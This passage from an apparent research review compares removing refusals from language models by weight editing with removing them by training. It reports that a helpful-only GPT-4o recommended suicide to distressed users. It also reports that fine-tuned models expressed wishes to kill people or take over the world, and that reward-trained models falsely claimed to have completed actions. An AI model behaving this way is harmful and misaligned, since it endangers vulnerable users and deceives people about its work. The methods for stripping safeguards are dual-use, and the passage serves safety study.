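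An edited model could also become callous without being malicious. Kabir and Tiganj found that abliteration somewhat damaged ethical judgement, so the change may not be limited to refusal. But Kim and colleagues' edited models attributed more of a mind to animals and were about as good as before at working out what characters in a story thought or wanted. Their answers to survey questions about feelings, including several about empathy, also moved closer to people's on average. None of this shows that the models care about anyone. A model can understand what others think and still be indifferent to them, and its description of its own empathy has the same weakness as its claims of consciousness.

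A better test would put the original and edited versions of a model in long conversations with simulated users who are distressed but never ask for anything harmful. Researchers would count how often each version encouraged self-harm or tried to manipulate the user. They would need the original for comparison because the Llama in Lu and colleagues' study encouraged suicidal thoughts even with its refusal direction intact.

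## Removing refusal by training instead

Developers can also stop a model from refusing by training it to comply, without removing any direction. Comparing these models with abliterated ones helps identify the cause of a side effect. A side effect that appears with both methods may come from the loss of refusal itself, but if it appears with only one, that method is probably the cause.

### Helpful-only models

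Developers train a helpful-only model to comply with every request, including harmful ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI uses for internal evaluations. OpenAI removed refusals and safety-related requests from the fine-tuning examples, then trained the model to answer every request, using a second model to score its replies. However, a helpful-only version of o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, still refused requests in some areas.

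The researchers gave the helpful-only GPT-4o 44 prompts, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. By this measure, 7 percent of the replies were misaligned. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

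The model may have recommended suicide to vulnerable users at a much higher rate than the average. Four of the 44 prompts came from such users. If every prompt counted equally in the average and all the suicide recommendations were replies to these four, the model recommended suicide in more than a third of its replies to them.

Unrequested harm like this has not been reported in the comparisons of original and abliterated models on harmless work. Wang and colleagues think the helpful-only training probably caused it. OpenAI had trained the model to supply cruel insults and instructions for self-harm on request, and the model then apparently offered them to people who had not asked for them.

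### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which means broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training.

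Wang and colleagues found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on good advice in the same subjects did not cause it. The helpful-only GPT-4o, when trained on bad advice, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they instead rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reward training because the model learns from its own replies.

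To explain the effect, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the training on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned replies, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such replies. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identifies features that suppress the misalignment.

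They explain this by proposing that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters that would plausibly give it, and these also behave badly in other ways. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, similarly describe ordinary fine-tuning as bringing out and refining one Assistant character from the many that a model can simulate. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea with models trained to show a particular character in one subject. These models also showed the character in subjects absent from the training, though much more strongly when it was sycophantic or made things up than when it was evil.

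Emergent misalignment is less consistent than early results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only 2 of 12 open models developed it consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Models also learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could prevent the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected the result, and recommends controlling for factors such as reply length. Whether a helpful-only model becomes misaligned may therefore depend on things that have little to do with refusal.

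The word "misalignment" also covers several kinds of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight of them separately, because models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. It counts a change as emergent misalignment only if both the prompts and the harmful content lie outside the subject of the training. The helpful-only GPT-4o's suicide recommendations meet the first condition, since the users' questions were harmless, but don't clearly meet the second, since the model's training had included instructions for self-harm. Wang and colleagues distinguish this narrow fault from the broad change that follows training on bad advice. Further fine-tuning on harmless answers written by people raised the model's misalignment score to up to three times its original level, but the bad replies were still mostly of the same few kinds.

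### What the examples imply about character

Training against refusal shows a model examples of an assistant that complies with harmful requests. The examples alone don't indicate why the assistant complies. It might be indifferent to harm, or it might be helping researchers with a safety test.

As a simplified example, suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 98 percent to a careful assistant and 1 percent each to an indifferent assistant and a safety tester. The careful assistant would write a given harmful reply 1 percent of the time, and each of the others 50 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each example of such a reply multiplies a character's probability by how likely that character was to write it, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. After two examples, the careful assistant has a probability of about 2 percent and the others about 49 percent each.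 More examples would make the careful assistant even less likely, but the other two would remain equally likely, because they are equally likely to write each reply. If other information about the character made the tester nine times as likely as the indifferent assistant at the start, that ratio would also stay the same after any number of examples.

Real training adjusts weights and doesn't do this calculation, but the example suggests a way to reduce the damage. In June 2026, Sosis, Roger and Khursheed reported a study that checked existing helpful-only models for emergent misalignment, leftover refusals, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), poor steerability (not behaving as instructions specify) and an incoherent character. They found that simple anti-refusal training can cause many of these faults, and that adding documents about the intended character and questions about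 character to the training reduces them.

If losing refusal directly caused the faults, information about character should reduce them only if it also restored refusals. The result therefore suggests that much of the damage comes from what the training conveys about the assistant. Some of the damage may have another cause, though, and no description of character would remove that part.

A weight edit doesn't train the model on any replies, so it conveys nothing of this kind. If emergent misalignment comes from the model inferring a character, abliteration should not cause it that way. Abliteration could still change a model's persona if the refusal direction overlaps with directions that affect persona. Such changes should depend on the particular model's geometry, whereas changes from training should depend more on what the examples contain.

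The difference may be smaller in a long conversation, where an abliterated model's earlier replies are part of its input. Once the model has complied with a harmful request, that input contains an example of an assistant that does so, and the model's persona might shift in response. Tests with only one question per conversation would miss this.

### Both methods on the same models

Two studies have each used both editing and training to remove refusal from the same original models, then run the same tests on all the versions. Kabir and Tiganj did this with their 7-billion-weight Qwen and 8-billion-weight Llama models. They trained the models in two ways, each using 64 requests. In one, the model learned to imitate harmful replies. In the other, reward training, the model received harmful requests without replies and wrote its own, and a judge model gave higher scores to replies that violated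 a safety policy more seriously.

All the resulting models complied with nearly every harmful request in the main test, but they differed in other ways. These are some of their scores, in percent. ToxiGen concerns hateful language. False acceptance is how often a model supplied information about something that does not exist, so lower is better.

| Test | Model | Original | Abliterated | Imitation | Reward |
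|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen | 83.8 | 84.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 |
| | Llama | 76.9 | 77.0 | 2.4 | 77.5 |
| IFEval | Qwen | 68.9 | 69.5 | 24.9 | 66.8 |
| | Llama | 60.3 | 60.9 | 23.6 | 60.9 |
| ToxiGen | Qwen | 83.4 | 68.4 | 58.7 | 82.9 |
| | Llama | 84.9 | 83.0 | 43.2 | 76.0 |
| False acceptance | Qwen | 60.8 | 75.5 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| | Llama | 16.0 | 12.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 |

Losing refusal can't by itself explain why Llama's arithmetic collapsed after imitation training, because the other two versions also lost refusal and kept their scores. The same applies to the failure to follow precise instructions. However, abliteration sometimes had larger side effects than reward training. It lowered Qwen's ToxiGen score by 15 points, while reward training hardly changed it.

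False acceptance is relevant to whether a model can still say "I don't know". Both kinds of training made the models invent information almost every time, and the reward-trained models also claimed to have completed actions they had no means of performing. Abliteration slightly improved Llama's results and worsened Qwen's. It may therefore weaken abstention in some models, but the training caused the near-total loss.

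Kabir and Tiganj then trained the reward-trained models for another 50 steps on only 16 prompts, this time rewarding them for admitting when they could not do something. False acceptance fell to 2.0 percent in Llama, well below the original model's 16.0 percent, and to 78.8 percent in Qwen. On a pooled set of harmful requests, compliance fell only slightly, from 80.7 to 75.6 percent in Llama and from 74.4 to 73.6 percent in Qwen. A model can therefore comply with most harmful requests and still admit its limits more often than the original did. This supports the conclusion from the work on character training, although here the researchers trained the missing behaviour directly.

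They also gave the models personality questionnaires, including one about "dark" traits. Imitation training changed the answers most in both model families. Abliteration and reward training had moderate effects, and which had the larger effect depended on the family and the questionnaire. The researchers treat the answers as descriptions of behaviour under standard prompts, not as evidence of human-like personality.

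They also restored the original model's refusal direction in the activations. This brought back much of the refusal in the abliterated models, some of it in the reward-trained models and none in those trained by imitation. The recovery in the abliterated models is unsurprising, because the edit had removed that direction. The lack of any recovery after imitation training suggests that this training changed much more than refusal.

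*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared weight editing with a different kind of training in six models of 4 to 14 billion weights, three of them reasoning models. The training set contained 5,000 samples, of which 98 percent were harmless passages for the model to complete and 2 percent were harmful requests with compliant answers. One test asked for summaries of council meetings, which a model has little reason to refuse. Training raised the share of summaries with factual errors by an average of 41.2 percentage points, while editing lowered it by 1.7 points.

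Training also reduced ordinary abilities more than editing did. Across seven tests, scores fell by an average of 13.4 percent of their original value after training and 2.2 percent after editing. The Llama 3.1 model's IFEval score dropped from 79.9 to 30.9 percent after training but was 80.3 percent after editing. One Qwen reasoning model was an exception, losing an average of 5.4 percent after editing and 2.8 percent after training. The edited version of that model also refused more often than the trained one, so removing more refusal does not explain its larger loss.

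Neither study shows that training has to do this much damage. Kabir and Tiganj edited and trained each model only once, and they trained the imitation models for longer to bring their compliance closer to that of the reward-trained models. They acknowledge that the length and settings of the training may account for some of the damage. In Halloran's study, the harmless passages could have caused some of the loss, because completing passages is unlike following instructions. Training a copy only on those passages would show how much. The harmful share of the training data was also far below the 25 to 75 percent of bad answers at which misalignment appeared in Wang and colleagues' mixtures. That threshold may not apply here, because those mixtures contained bad advice or insecure code, but the low share is one reason to doubt that an inferred character explains Halloran's results.

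The drop in TruthfulQA scores is the clearest candidate for an effect of losing refusal itself, since it followed every method in every model in both studies. In Kabir and Tiganj's Qwen model, the score fell almost as much after abliteration (2.7 points) as after reward training (2.9 points), although the methods work very differently. In Llama, it fell 4.2 points after abliteration and 10.0 after reward training, so the method also seems to have contributed to the drop.

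These two studies did not test for emergent misalignment or sycophancy, so the prediction that abliteration avoids the faults of an inferred character remains largely untested. A direct test would remove refusal from copies of one model by both methods until the copies complied about equally often. Researchers would then give every copy the 44 prompts that drew unrequested harm from the helpful-only GPT-4o, along with questions that tend to elicit flattery. Another copy, trained with documents about the intended character, would show how much of any difference came from what the training examples had implied about the model's character.
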